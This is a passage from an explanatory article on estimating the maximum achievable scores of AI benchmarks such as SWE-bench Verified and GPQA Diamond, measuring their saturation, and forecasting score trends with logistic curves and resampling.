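On RE-Bench, METR's set of seven machine-learning research tasks, the human score is far from the top of the scale. Each task comes with working code, and the test-taker tries to improve the result, for example by making a program run faster on a graphics card. Because the tasks use different measures, METR rescaled the scores so that the starting code gets 0 and a reference result set by human experts gets 1, but scores can go above 1.

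Epoch AI gives an estimated maximum score for each of the seven tasks, ranging from 1.25 to 2.53 and averaging 1.82. The best result at the end of 2025 was 1.13, from Gemini 3 Pro, which is above the human reference but only 62% of the way from the starting code to the average maximum.

Even the 62% is approximate because the run included only five of the seven tasks. The average maximum for those five is between 1.54 and 2.03, depending on which they were, so the model had covered between 56% and 73% of the range. Two of the seven tasks also account for more than half of the distance between the human reference and the maximum, so a model could beat the experts on all seven and still score far below the maximum.

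Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) recommends more optimisation benchmarks of this sort, because they remain useful after AI passes the human baseline. One example is AlgoTune, which measures how much AI can speed up numerical programs.

The Forecasting Research Institute likewise says that matching superforecasters on ForecastBench doesn't mean the benchmark is saturated, since their median score is only a human reference point. The highest achievable score must be below perfect, because even an ideal forecaster can't predict some events, but nobody knows how far below.

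### Estimating a ceiling from audits

For a benchmark with right and wrong answers, estimating the ceiling mostly means estimating how many tasks are faulty. The most direct way is to have experts check questions whether or not models got them right. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a close review of 99 physics questions from *Humanity's Last Exam*, a test of about 2,500 very hard academic questions. The review found 16 reference answers that were incorrect or physically impossible. This suggests a ceiling of about 84% for such questions, but because the sample is small, the error rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 23%. The review also covered only text questions that have an exact answer and need several steps of reasoning, so other parts of the exam may have more or fewer errors.

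Expert time is expensive, so auditors often check only the tasks that strong models fail, where faulty tasks tend to collect. If models fail a share $u$ of all tasks, and a share $f$ of the failures that auditors check turn out to be faulty, then

$$\text{ceiling} \approx 1 - u \times f$$

Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, used this method on a set of 500 software repairs. OpenAI released the set in August 2024 as a cleaner version of SWE-bench, after three experts had reviewed each task. Brand and Denain found 85 tasks (17%) that none of the five best submissions on the leaderboard had solved. They examined 40 of these and judged 14 (35%) to be invalid. The estimated error rate is therefore $0.17 \times 0.35$, or about 6%.

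This calculation assumes that every task solved by at least one submission is sound. When Brand and Denain instead assumed that tasks solved by only one or two of the five submissions were faulty at the same rate, the estimate rose to 10%. Their final estimate was that 5% to 10% of tasks are faulty, which puts the ceiling at 90% to 95%. The 6% figure also depends on which 40 tasks happened to be chosen, and that alone would allow anything from about 4% to 8%. They were also deliberately strict. For example, they rejected a task that described a bug with negative hours because its tests also checked negative minutes, though a careful programmer might well have fixed both.

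Counting only the errors people happen to notice gives a much worse estimate. In 2025 Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of FrontierMath problems and, to be conservative, assumed 10%. Its later audit found errors in 42%.

Disagreement between experts may also help estimate a benchmark's accuracy ceiling. NYU researchers proposed using the rate of expert agreement on GPQA, 74%, as its ceiling, reasoning that questions without agreement probably contain mistakes. This estimate is too low if experts sometimes get sound questions wrong, which they surely do on questions this hard. The 95% record on GPQA Diamond doesn't prove that 74% is too low for GPQA as a whole, because experts' answers decided which questions went into the Diamond set.

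The evaluator's own machines can also lower the highest score a model can reach. According to its *SWE-bench Verified* page, Epoch AI leaves out 16 of the benchmark's 500 tasks because they don't run reliably on its systems, for instance when their tests need network access. Keeping those tasks could lower a model's score by up to 3.2 percentage points for reasons unrelated to the model.

### Tasks that any model has ever solved

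The share of tasks that at least one model has solved is a lower limit on the highest achievable score, since those tasks must be solvable. Some leaderboards publish this share. Princeton HAL's leaderboard for *SWE-bench Verified Mini*, a smaller version of SWE-bench Verified, includes an "any agent" result as a sign of how saturated the test is.

Epoch AI reported in early 2026 that 87% of the tasks in the full benchmark had been solved by at least one model in its own runs. The best single score at the time was 80.9%. Epoch AI used the 87% figure and the error estimate of 5% to 10% to argue that faulty tasks probably did not keep the best score near 81%.

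That is a sound use of the number, but 87% would have been a poor estimate of the ceiling. The share can only rise as people test more models, and it also depends on the harness. Scores rose significantly when Epoch AI upgraded its harness in February 2026, so some of the tasks that earlier models failed may have been hard only in the older setup.

The number can also be too high to serve as a lower limit. On a multiple-choice test, it includes lucky guesses, as does the union of several people's answers. In software, it can include repairs that pass the tests but are still wrong. Brand and Denain note that some passing repairs may introduce new bugs that the tests don't cover.

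### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark it had helped create. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives faulty tests and leaked solutions as the reasons.

OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one, and a further team checked any problem they reported. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138, or 82 tasks:

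- In 49 tasks the tests were too narrow and rejected correct repairs. One imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appeared nowhere in the task description, so a working repair with a different function name would fail.
- In 26 tasks the tests were too wide and checked for things the description didn't mention. One description covered a single bug, but the tests came from a change that had fixed three.
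- Seven had other problems.

If none of the 82 tasks could be solved, the ceiling would be 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. This is lower than Brand and Denain's estimate partly because OpenAI audited a wider group of tasks. A task that o3 solved in 40 of its 64 runs was in OpenAI's sample but would probably not be among those that all five top submissions failed. Some of OpenAI's flawed tasks were therefore unfair but not impossible, and a task that a good model passes half the time lowers the ceiling by less than a whole task.

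The other reason was that the models' training data had included answers. The tasks come from public projects whose later versions contain the fixes. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for 15 turns per task to check what they had memorized. Each could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had it.

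| Date | Basis | Result |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Brand and Denain's audit | Ceiling of 90% to 95% |
| Early 2026 | Tasks solved by any model in Epoch AI's runs | Ceiling of at least 87% |
| February 2026 | OpenAI's audit | Ceiling of about 84% if flawed tasks are impossible |
| September 2026 | Best single model, tested by Vals AI | Score of 97% |

The score in the last row is higher than all of the estimates. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard, which ends on September 1, 2026, has Claude Opus 5 first at 97.0%, followed by models at 96.4%, 96.2%, 95.6% and 95.4%. Claude Opus 5 solved 485 tasks, so it must have solved at least 67 of the 82 that OpenAI had found flawed.

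There are two likely explanations. Better models may guess what the tests require, for example by following a project's naming habits, or they may remember the original fixes. The results by difficulty fit both. GPT-5.2 solved 89% of the tasks that would take an engineer under 15 minutes and only 38% of those that would take one to four hours. DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 solved 97% of the short tasks and all 42 of the longer ones. Its few remaining failures are unrelated to difficulty, as you'd expect if most of those tasks are faulty or if the model remembered the answers.

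Either way, a faultless engineer who had never seen these projects would probably score below 97%. Once solutions are in the training data, a model can score above the ceiling for an honest test-taker. A leaderboard forecast should therefore allow for scores above an audited ceiling, since treating 84% as a hard limit would have ruled out scores that models reached about six months later. The last ten points or so are weak evidence of how well models repair unfamiliar software.

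### An index of saturation

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* distinguishes saturation from stagnation. In stagnation, the top models are tied well below the ceiling, and a better kind of model may separate them again. The paper's slides give the first version of ARC-AGI as an example of a benchmark that can recover this way.

The study's saturation index compares the best score, $s_1$, with the score of the $k$th-best model, $s_k$. By default $k$ is 5, because most of the leaderboards in the study had five to seven recent, capable models. The first step is to replace the number of questions, $n$, with a smaller "effective" number:

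$$n_{\text{eff}} = n^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha = 0.5 \text{ by default}$$

The standard error of the difference between the two scores is then

$$SE_\Delta = \sqrt{\frac{s_1(1-s_1) + s_k(1-s_k)}{n_{\text{eff}}}}$$

and the index compares the gap with this error:

$$R = \frac{s_1 - s_k}{SE_\Delta}, \qquad S = e^{-R^2}$$

If the first and fifth models are tied, $R$ is 0 and the index is 1. As the gap grows, the index falls towards 0. Values below 0.01 count as very low saturation, 0.01 to 0.3 as low, 0.3 to 0.7 as moderate, 0.7 to 0.9 as high and 0.9 or more as very high.

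Take a benchmark of 500 questions on which the best model scores 95% and the fifth 92%. The exponent makes an enormous difference:

| | $\alpha = 0.5$ | $\alpha = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Effective number of questions | 22.4 | 500 |
| Standard error of the difference | 7.4 points | 1.6 points |
| $R$ | 0.41 | 1.93 |
| Index | 0.85 | 0.02 |
| Category | High | Low |

An exponent of 1 gives the ordinary standard error for two independent scores. The default exponent treats the 500 questions as if there were only 22. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* justifies this default by the range of test sizes in its sample, from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand. With the ordinary formula, the largest tests would have tiny standard errors and would hardly ever count as saturated.

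This is a weak reason, because large tests do measure more precisely. A better argument for a smaller effective size is that some errors, such as those from a bad prompt or harness, don't shrink as the test grows, but that doesn't justify a square root in particular. With the default, if the leader scores 95% on 500 questions, the fifth model can be as much as 4.6 points behind and the benchmark still counts as highly saturated. By the ordinary formula, that gap is 2.8 standard errors, which is good evidence of a real difference.

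The ordinary exponent of 1 is also a problem, because a benchmark that couldn't separate its top models at all would typically count as having low saturation. If five equally good models had independent errors, the gap between first and fifth would average about 1.6 standard errors by luck alone, and a gap of that size gives an index of 0.07. The gap would be smaller if the models answered the same questions, but the categories clearly don't suit this exponent.

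The study's sensitivity test shows the same thing. Changing the exponent from 0.5 to 1 leaves the ranking of benchmarks largely intact (rank correlation 0.92), but only 18.3% of benchmarks stay in the same category. Comparing the leader with the third model instead of the fifth keeps 48.3% in the same category. The index is therefore much more useful for ranking benchmarks by saturation than for counting how many are saturated.

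The other weakness is that the index hardly depends on how high the scores are. A 500-question test gets 0.95 if the top scores are 32% and 29%, but only 0.85 if they are 95% and 92%, although in the first case even the best model fails about two-thirds of the questions. The study uses the best observed score in place of the true ceiling, so the leading model is at the ceiling by definition. LiveBench, a regularly updated test of several skills, got 0.99 with top scores of around 79%, while MATH-500 got 0.92 with top scores of 98% to 99%. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* acknowledges that progress on LiveBench has probably stalled before the benchmark was solved, but the index doesn't distinguish stalled benchmarks from solved ones.

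A reader should therefore use the index only with an estimate of the ceiling. For SWE-bench Verified in September 2026, the first and fifth scores were 97.0% and 95.4%, which give an index of 0.92 with the default exponent but 0.17 with an exponent of 1. Scores this high leave little doubt that the test is nearly solved, and Vals AI no longer runs it on new models.

### How common saturation is

The study applied the index to 60 text benchmarks, mostly ones that had appeared in at least five reports from major developers. Nearly half (29) had high or very high saturation, including 14 with very high saturation. That share is only a rough description of the field because the results are sensitive to the exponent.

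Older benchmarks were more often saturated, with the share rising from 42.9% for those released in the past two years to 54.5% for those more than five years old. That difference alone was not statistically significant, but age was one of the two most consistent predictors of saturation in a model that accounted for several properties at once. This fits the idea that developers gradually adapt their models to a fixed test. Citation counts had no significant link with saturation after adjusting for age.

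Test size was the other consistent predictor, and larger tests were less saturated. This is partly a result of the formula, which gives top scores of 95% and 92% an index of 0.85 on a test with 500 questions but 0.51 on one with 8,000. Larger tests do measure performance more precisely, but the finding doesn't show that models take longer to master them.

The slides list private test sets among the measures that do not prevent saturation. The evidence for this is weak because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. If the true rate of saturation were 50%, the observed rate among four benchmarks would have a standard error of 25 percentage points, so the study could have missed a large benefit. The index also doesn't measure whether high scores come from memory, as many on SWE-bench Verified may have. Keeping questions private makes this less likely.

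Multilingual benchmarks were on average 16 months younger than English-only ones, which may explain why they at first appeared more resistant to saturation. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of comparable age, though the study can't show that the experts were the cause.

### Right once and right every time

A model can score near the ceiling on single attempts and still make too many mistakes for people to rely on it. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) measured this in *Humanity's First Exam* with 544 questions that need no special knowledge. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four, made up of an original and three variants that change details such as names, word order or the image but keep the same logic.

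Each model answered every question six times. If it was right $c$ times out of six, the chance that four attempts picked from the six are all right is $\binom{c}{4} / \binom{6}{4}$. Multiplying this over the four questions gives the family's score, the chance that all 16 attempts are right:

$$\prod_{j=1}^{4} \frac{\binom{c_j}{4}}{\binom{6}{4}}$$

The rule is so strict that a model with one mistake in its 24 answers to a family scores one-third for that family, because only 5 of the 15 ways to pick four attempts avoid the mistake.

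| Model | Right on a single attempt | Right on all 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 96.1% | 79.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

The first five models score 96% to 98% on single attempts but average 86% on consistency, which requires every attempt to be right. The stricter rule also widens the gaps between models' scores. The saturation index, with its default exponent, is 0.89 for the five best single-attempt scores and 0.48 for the five best consistency scores. Changing the scoring rule can make a nearly solved benchmark useful again without any new questions.

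By the other meanings of "solved", this exam is nearly solved. All the models in the table scored higher than people, who answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly on one attempt. The highest achievable score is also close to 100%. When Kelly and colleagues had Claude Fable 5.2 review the answers marked wrong, it flagged only 3% of them as possibly correct.

Kelly and colleagues conclude that top models fail these tasks mainly because they are inconsistent, and rarely because they lack the ability. This is less convincing for the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, which got 97.9% of questions right at least once in four attempts and 97.5% right all four times. Nearly all of its failures are on the roughly 2% of questions it got wrong all four times, which looks more like a few narrow gaps in ability than random lapses. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions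 that a model never got right, and the rest from questions it sometimes got right.

The exam also can't show that people are more reliable than models, because nobody asked the human participants to answer the same question repeatedly or to try the variants. If they had a 9.2% chance of a mistake on every attempt, they would get all 16 attempts right only 21% of the time. Their actual rate is unknown but probably higher, since there are some questions they would always get right.

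The failure rates don't carry over to everyday use either. Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one model in an earlier group had failed it, so the exam targets known weaknesses. Most of the 18 models came out after the questions were finished, but new models often share some of their predecessors' weaknesses.

Epoch AI suspects that simple questions that models get wrong have limited practical relevance, because a model would be more likely to detect its own mistake in a longer task. This is plausible for careless errors in text but less so for vision errors, which made up 73% of the wrong answers in *Humanity's First Exam*. A model that misreads an image the same way each time won't detect the error by checking its work. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high added 42 points to its consistency on mathematical and procedural questions but only 3 points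 on vision.

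## How the record series is built and extended

A forecast depends on how fast scores are rising as well as on the ceiling that limits them. Forecasters project the rise by building a record series from published results, fitting a curve to it and extending the curve. The choices they make at each step can move the forecast by months. GPQA Diamond is a good example because its series covers three years and the test is now nearly solved, so old forecasts can be compared with actual scores.

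### Choosing the entries

The model's release date is usually the best date for a record, since it doesn't depend on when an evaluator ran the test. Using release dates also lets the series start before the benchmark was published. GPQA appeared at the end of 2023, but evaluators have since tested models from the summer before. If the series used test dates, those models' scores would bunch together with their successors' scores, and early progress would look much faster than it was.

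Release dates can be ambiguous. Epoch AI dates the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo to January 25, 2024 in its table of ECI scores, 80 days later than in its GPQA table. OpenAI announced o1's score in September 2024 but released the full model in December, so either date is defensible.

The evaluator, the prompt and the scoring rule should also stay the same, because small differences can create false records. An older table from Epoch AI lists GPT-4 at 33% on GPQA Diamond and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 56%, while a later one lists them at 31% and 54%. The standard errors are about three points, so the differences between the tables are probably due to chance. But someone who compared one model's score from the old table with another model's score from the new one could still find a false record.

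Mixing in scores from developers seems to do little harm on this benchmark. Epoch AI compared its own results with published ones for one model from each of eight developers and found no significant differences, though it could not have detected gaps smaller than about four to six points. The seven scores that developers reported themselves averaged 1.1 points higher than Epoch AI's.

Finally, the forecaster removes every result that was not a record. By the default rule in Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), a model counts only if it scored strictly higher than all earlier releases, so ties don't count. The GPQA Diamond table from Epoch AI has nearly 70 results for models released before 2025, but only eight of them were records:

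| Release date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| June 13, 2023 | GPT-4 | 31% |
| July 11, 2023 | Claude 2 | 35% |
| November 6, 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | 42% |
| February 29, 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 47% |
| May 13, 2024 | GPT-4o | 49% |
| June 20, 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54% |
| September 12, 2024 | o1-mini | 62% |
| December 17, 2024 | o1 | 77% |

The record rose four more times by July 2025, and the table ends that September. To continue the series, a forecaster has to use another evaluator's scores and should mark where they begin. Vals AI gives o1 73% and Grok 4 88%, while Epoch AI gives them 77% and 87%. Because the differences go in opposite directions, adding a fixed correction to the later scores would not make the two series comparable.

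### The shapes of past series

A curve is useful only if scores tend to follow one. The largest study of this question, now several years old, is *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022). It collected results for 3,765 benchmarks in computer vision and language from the original Papers with Code. Only 51% had results from three or more dates, so about half had too little history to extrapolate.

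They then took the series with at least five entries over at least a year and sorted them by shape. These 1,079 series came from 654 benchmarks, since some benchmarks have several metrics. The last column of the table gives the likely result of extending the early trend in a straight line.

| Pattern | Series | Share | Forecast from the early trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | 460 | 43% | About right until scores approach the ceiling |
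| Early rise, then stagnation | 378 | 35% | Too high |
| Stagnation, then a burst | 241 | 22% | Much too low |

Scores on ImageNet, a test of image recognition, rose steadily, and a forecaster could have extended the trend for years and been roughly right. On UCF101, a test of recognising actions in videos, scores rose quickly and then stopped, so the same method would have predicted gains that didn't happen.

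Ott and colleagues give three possible causes of stagnation: the technology has stopped improving, researchers have lost interest, or scores have reached the ceiling. Scores at the ceiling will stay flat however good the models get, but if researchers have only stopped submitting results, the next strong model tested could set a record by a wide margin. A forecaster can often tell which cause applies by looking at an audit of the benchmark and at how many recent models have been tested on it.

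Bursts are the hardest to predict because their timing can't be inferred from the flat period before them. On ARC-AGI-3, the record in the standard harness was 1.5% in June 2026 and 62.7% in September. Someone who extended the spring trend would have expected the benchmark to remain unsaturated for decades.

The shares in the table are a rough guide at best. The researchers could recognise a burst only after it had happened, and some of the series they classed as stagnant in 2022 may have had a burst since. Most of their data also come from a time when teams built separate systems for each task. Today a single general-purpose model can set records on dozens of benchmarks on the day of its release, so bursts on different benchmarks are more likely to coincide.

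### A curve with a floor and a ceiling

A straight line eventually predicts a score above 100%. The usual alternative is a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that rises slowly, then fast, then slowly again towards a ceiling. For a benchmark with floor $g$ and ceiling $c$, the score $s$ at time $t$ is

$$s(t) = g + \frac{c-g}{1+e^{-k(t-t_0)}}$$

Here $t_0$ is the date at which the score is halfway between floor and ceiling, and $k$ sets how steep the curve is. The distance already covered is $s-g$, and the distance still to go is $c-s$. Dividing one by the other cancels most of the formula:

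$$\frac{s-g}{c-s} = e^{k(t-t_0)}$$

Taking logarithms gives

$$\ln\left(\frac{s-g}{c-s}\right) = k(t-t_0)$$

The right-hand side is a straight line in time, so a forecaster can convert every score with the expression on the left, fit a line by ordinary regression and convert the result back into scores.

Suppose a benchmark has a floor of zero, and the record was 20% a year ago and is 50% today. A straight line through these scores rises by 30 points a year and reaches 90% in another 1.3 years. With a ceiling of 100%, the converted score rose from $\ln(20/80) = -1.39$ to $\ln(50/50) = 0$, or 1.39 in a year. At that rate, it takes 1.6 years to reach $\ln(90/10) = 2.20$, the converted score for 90%.

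If 8% of the questions are faulty, the ceiling is 92%. The converted score then rose from $\ln(20/72) = -1.28$ to $\ln(50/42) = 0.17$, about as fast as in the previous calculation. A score of 90% is only two points below this ceiling, so its converted value is $\ln(90/2) = 3.81$. At that rate, the score takes 2.5 years to reach 90%.

| Assumption | Rise per year | Time until 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 30 points | 1.3 years |
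| Logistic, ceiling 100% | 1.39 | 1.6 years |
| Logistic, ceiling 92% | 1.46 | 2.5 years |

All three curves pass exactly through both scores, so the data can't show which one is right. More data don't help much while scores are low, because the early part of a logistic curve looks the same whatever its ceiling. An audit of the questions can therefore improve a forecast more than another year of scores.

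### Testing the method on GPQA Diamond

The eight records up to the end of 2024 are enough to fit a curve and test it against later records. A logistic curve with a floor of 25% and a ceiling of 100% has a fitted steepness of 1.84 per year, so the ratio of the distance covered from the floor to the distance remaining to the ceiling grows about sixfold each year. The table compares later records with this curve, a logistic curve with a ceiling of 90% and a straight line, all fitted to the same eight scores.

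| Release date | Model | Tested by | Score | Logistic, ceiling 100% | Logistic, ceiling 90% | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 24, 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Epoch AI | 80% | 79% | 77% | 75% |
| March 25, 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Epoch AI | 84% | 81% | 78% | 77% |
| June 5, 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (new version) | Epoch AI | 85% | 86% | 82% | 82% |
| July 9, 2025 | Grok 4 | Epoch AI | 87% | 87% | 83% | 85% |
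| November 18, 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Vals AI | 92% | 93% | 87% | 94% |
| February 19, 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Vals AI | 95% | 95% | 88% | 101% |

On the four records from Epoch AI, the curve with a ceiling of 100% was off by 1.4 points on average, which is less than the standard error of the scores. The other two curves were off by about four points. Until the summer of 2025 the straight line was no worse than the curve with the low ceiling, but by February 2026 it had passed 100%.

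More recently, scores have fallen slightly behind the best curve. According to Artificial Analysis' *GPQA*, GPT-6 Astra leads with 96.3%. The curve gives 98% for September 2026, when the model was released. The gap is small enough to be chance, but a few faulty questions would also explain it.

This test makes the method look better than it is. Scores near the top are easy to predict, since any guess between 90% and 100% for February 2026 would have been within about five points. The ceiling also happened to be high. In 2024 a forecaster could reasonably have put it at 90%, given how often experts disagreed about GPQA questions, which would have ruled out a score of 95%. A forecaster at the end of 2024 also might not have had all eight scores, because Epoch AI may have tested some of the models later.

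### Why a handful of records is fragile

Record-setters are the right systems for tracking what the best AI can do. Most results come from small or cheap models that weren't meant to compete for the top score, so a trend through all of them would describe the typical release. But keeping only eight results and discarding about 60 makes the forecast depend heavily on each of the eight. A lucky score early in the series is particularly harmful because it can stop several later models from counting as records and flatten the trend.

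In July 2024, a forecaster would have had only the first six records. A logistic fit to them with a ceiling of 100% predicts a score of 90% in early November 2025. An ordinary measurement error in the score of GPT-4, a model from the previous year, would shift that date by three to four months. If GPT-4 had scored 28% instead of 31%, a change of about one standard error, the forecast would be July 2025, and if it had scored 34%, the forecast would be February 2026.

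Sevilla and Riedel (2020), in *Forecasting timelines of quantum computing*, used resampling to deal with the same problem in another field. They had data on 39 quantum computers and wanted to extend the records for size and error rate. They proceeded as follows:

1. Draw 39 entries at random from the full dataset, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
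2. Keep only the entries that are records within this sample.
3. Fit a trend to those records and note the date at which it reaches the milestone.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times and report the middle of the resulting dates and the range that contains 90% of them.

Each entry is missing from about 36% of the samples, so no single outlier can control the result. Because sampling comes before record selection, a system that was narrowly beaten can become a record when its rival is missing. On GPQA Diamond, Llama 3.1-405B scored 51% in July 2024, a month after Claude 3.5 Sonnet had reached 54%. In samples without Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama's score becomes a record and fills the gap that Claude's absence would leave in the trend.

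They estimated a 90% range of 2039 to 2058 for when quantum computers could break RSA-2048, a common encryption standard. A single line through the records would not have shown this uncertainty. They also tested the method by fitting it to older data and predicting later years. One of the 10 results fell outside the 90% range, which is what a good method should produce, but this is weak evidence. A method that missed a quarter of the time would still have no more than one miss in about one of four such tests, and the 10 predictions covered only four different years.

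Resampling can't correct a wrong choice of curve or data. Sevilla and Riedel's forecasts became substantially more optimistic when they used only systems from 2014 onwards, and far more pessimistic when they fitted all systems instead of only the record-setting ones. They conclude that such choices make a significant difference and reduce confidence in the main result.

### Scores near the floor and the ceiling

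The example with GPT-4 shows how little a score near the floor reveals. GPT-4's 31% was only six points above guessing, so an error of three points changes the apparent distance from the floor by half. The conversion to logarithms magnifies this. For a small error in the score, the error in the converted value is larger by the factor

$$\frac{c-g}{(s-g)(c-s)}$$

This factor is smallest halfway between the floor and the ceiling and grows towards both ends. On the GPQA Diamond curve, one point of score corresponds to 11 days of progress when the record is 54%, but to 36 days at 31% and about 42 days at 95%. Scores near the ends are therefore the least informative, so it is better to weight each converted score by how precisely it is known, or to leave out scores at the extremes, than to weight every record equally.

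Leaving out scores near the floor can change the forecast a great deal. Without GPT-4 and Claude 2, the two records closest to the floor, a forecast made in July 2024 would have predicted 90% in August 2026 instead of November 2025. The November 2025 date was almost exactly right, but this doesn't show that the two low scores were reliable. The other four records were rising more slowly, and the forecast without the low scores was too late mainly because the next generation of models was so much better.

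Some scores are below the floor. Mistral 7B got 13% on GPQA Diamond, about half the score expected from guessing. Epoch AI explains that models get no credit for a correct answer in the wrong format. The logistic conversion fails for such a score because a negative number has no logarithm. This rarely affects records, but it affects the first results on a new benchmark, when most models are close to the floor.

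Epoch AI gives a model a capability score in a single domain, such as mathematics, only if it scores between 5% and 95% of the usable range on at least two benchmarks. On GPQA Diamond, those limits correspond to raw scores of about 29% and 96%. All eight records used in the fit fall within these limits, though GPT-4's does so narrowly.

### What sets the steepness

How quickly a benchmark goes from nearly unsolved to nearly solved depends on how fast models improve and how much its questions differ in difficulty. Suppose that models solve a question as soon as their capability exceeds its difficulty. Scores will then rise from near zero to near 100% quickly if the questions are about equally hard, and gradually if they range from easy to very hard.

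Epoch AI expresses this with a logistic curve in which capability takes the place of time:

$$s = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha(C-D)}}$$

$C$ is the model's capability on the ECI, a scale that combines many benchmarks. $D$ is the benchmark's overall difficulty, and $\alpha$ is larger when the questions are more alike. If capability grows by $r$ points a year, the steepness over time is $k = \alpha r$.

Two mathematics tests illustrate the difference. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, LLaMA-7B scored 11% and GPT-4 scored 92%, and the two models are about 30 points apart on the ECI. On OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 7% and GPT-5 mini scored 87%, but they are only 14 points apart. The comparison is rough because individual models can be unusually good or bad at one test, but it suggests that the competition problems vary less in difficulty and that such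 a test will saturate sooner once models begin to make progress on it.

If a benchmark's developers publish the difficulty of each question, for example as the share of people who solve it, a forecaster can use the spread of difficulty before there is much of a record series. If the spread is narrow, scores may rise very suddenly.

### When a new training method changes the trend

The other part of the formula, the rate at which capability grows, can change without warning. In September 2024 OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI estimates that the best ECI score has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for the earlier type of model. Extending the older trend to June 2026 gives a score of about 144, but Claude Fable 5 scored 162.

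Such a change is hard to date precisely, even afterwards. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI put the acceleration of the ECI in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model came out. The same kind of analysis of METR's measure of task length put it in October. Records are too infrequent to date a break to within a few months, so a forecaster at the time would probably have needed several more releases to be confident of it.

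The effect also differed between benchmarks. On GPQA Diamond it looks like a single jump. Extrapolating the six records before reasoning models gives 70% for the day o1 came out, and o1 scored 77%. Afterwards, the converted scores rose at roughly the old rate, though with so few records a moderate change in the rate could easily go unnoticed. Epoch AI cites GPQA as an example of a benchmark that remained useful after a change of method, since models took another year to saturate it.

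In April 2026, Epoch AI looked for an acceleration in four measures and found strong evidence in three. The exception was WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks in which models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. WeirdML had only about a year of earlier data, so the analysis could have missed an acceleration there. The other three measures mainly cover programming and mathematics, where a program can check answers automatically, which makes training easier. The faster trend may therefore not apply to abilities that are harder to check, such as judging the quality of an argument.

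### Whether to extrapolate at all

Given these problems, a sceptic could reasonably argue that fitting curves to benchmark scores only makes guesses look more precise than they are. More than a fifth of the series in the 2022 study ended in a burst, and about a third stalled. Sevilla and Riedel cite a study of 37 technologies in which clear jumps were much rarer, with a chance of about 0.1% a year for each trend. Benchmarks are far less regular, partly because they measure a narrow range of ability that the best models pass through within a few years.

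The best argument for extrapolating anyway is that the alternatives are usually worse. An expert who predicts a score without looking at the trend still assumes some rate of progress. A fitted curve makes that assumption explicit, so others can check it. As Sevilla and Riedel point out, people who predict much faster progress than the trend then have to explain what will speed it up. People who predict that progress is about to stop also have to explain why. The trend also reflects many causes that are hard to forecast separately, such as spending, better algorithms and more data, and these rarely all change at once.

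This argument supports using the trend as a starting point but not relying on a single curve, because reasonable fitting choices lead to quite different forecasts. The table shows when models would first have scored 90% on GPQA Diamond, according to different fits to the records from before 2025. Each row changes one choice in the main fit.

| Choice | Predicted date of 90% |
|---|---|
| o1 dated by its announcement | Mid-June 2025 |
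| Main fit: logistic, ceiling 100%, all eight records | End of August 2025 |
| Straight line | Mid-September 2025 |
| Without GPT-4 | Early October 2025 |
| Without o1 | End of October 2025 |
| Ceiling 95% | Late November 2025 |
| Ceiling 90% | Never |

The first model in these data to pass 90% was Gemini 3 Pro, on November 18, 2025. The main fit predicted the scores well but put this date 11 weeks too early, because a small error in the score becomes a large error in the date once the curve flattens. Dropping single records and changing the dating rule gives a range from June to October, which includes the true date only if the forecaster also allows for a lower ceiling. The fit with a ceiling of 95% came closest, but this was partly luck, since GPT-6 Astra has since scored above 95%.

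A curve's past accuracy can help decide how much weight it deserves. Epoch AI fitted eight types of curve, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a fixed date. It fitted each curve to the early data, measured how well the curve predicted the following months, then added one more observation and repeated this. It also checked whether removing a single observation would change which curve ranked first. Separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models did best on the three measures that had accelerated, but several other curves did nearly as well on each, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

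It also repeated the analysis with other versions of the record series. One used only the main numbered releases from three large developers. Another filled in a value for every day between records, so that a period with many small releases would not look like faster progress. The main conclusions stayed the same, which is better evidence for them than a good fit to any one version.

A single benchmark seldom has enough records for such a comparison, since each curve needs at least four or five points to predict anything. When there are too few, a forecaster can fit a logistic curve with each of two or three plausible ceilings, resample the results for each ceiling and give the combined range of dates. The forecaster should extend this range to earlier dates if a new training method is spreading, and to later dates if nobody has audited the questions.

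## Measuring difficulty by human working time

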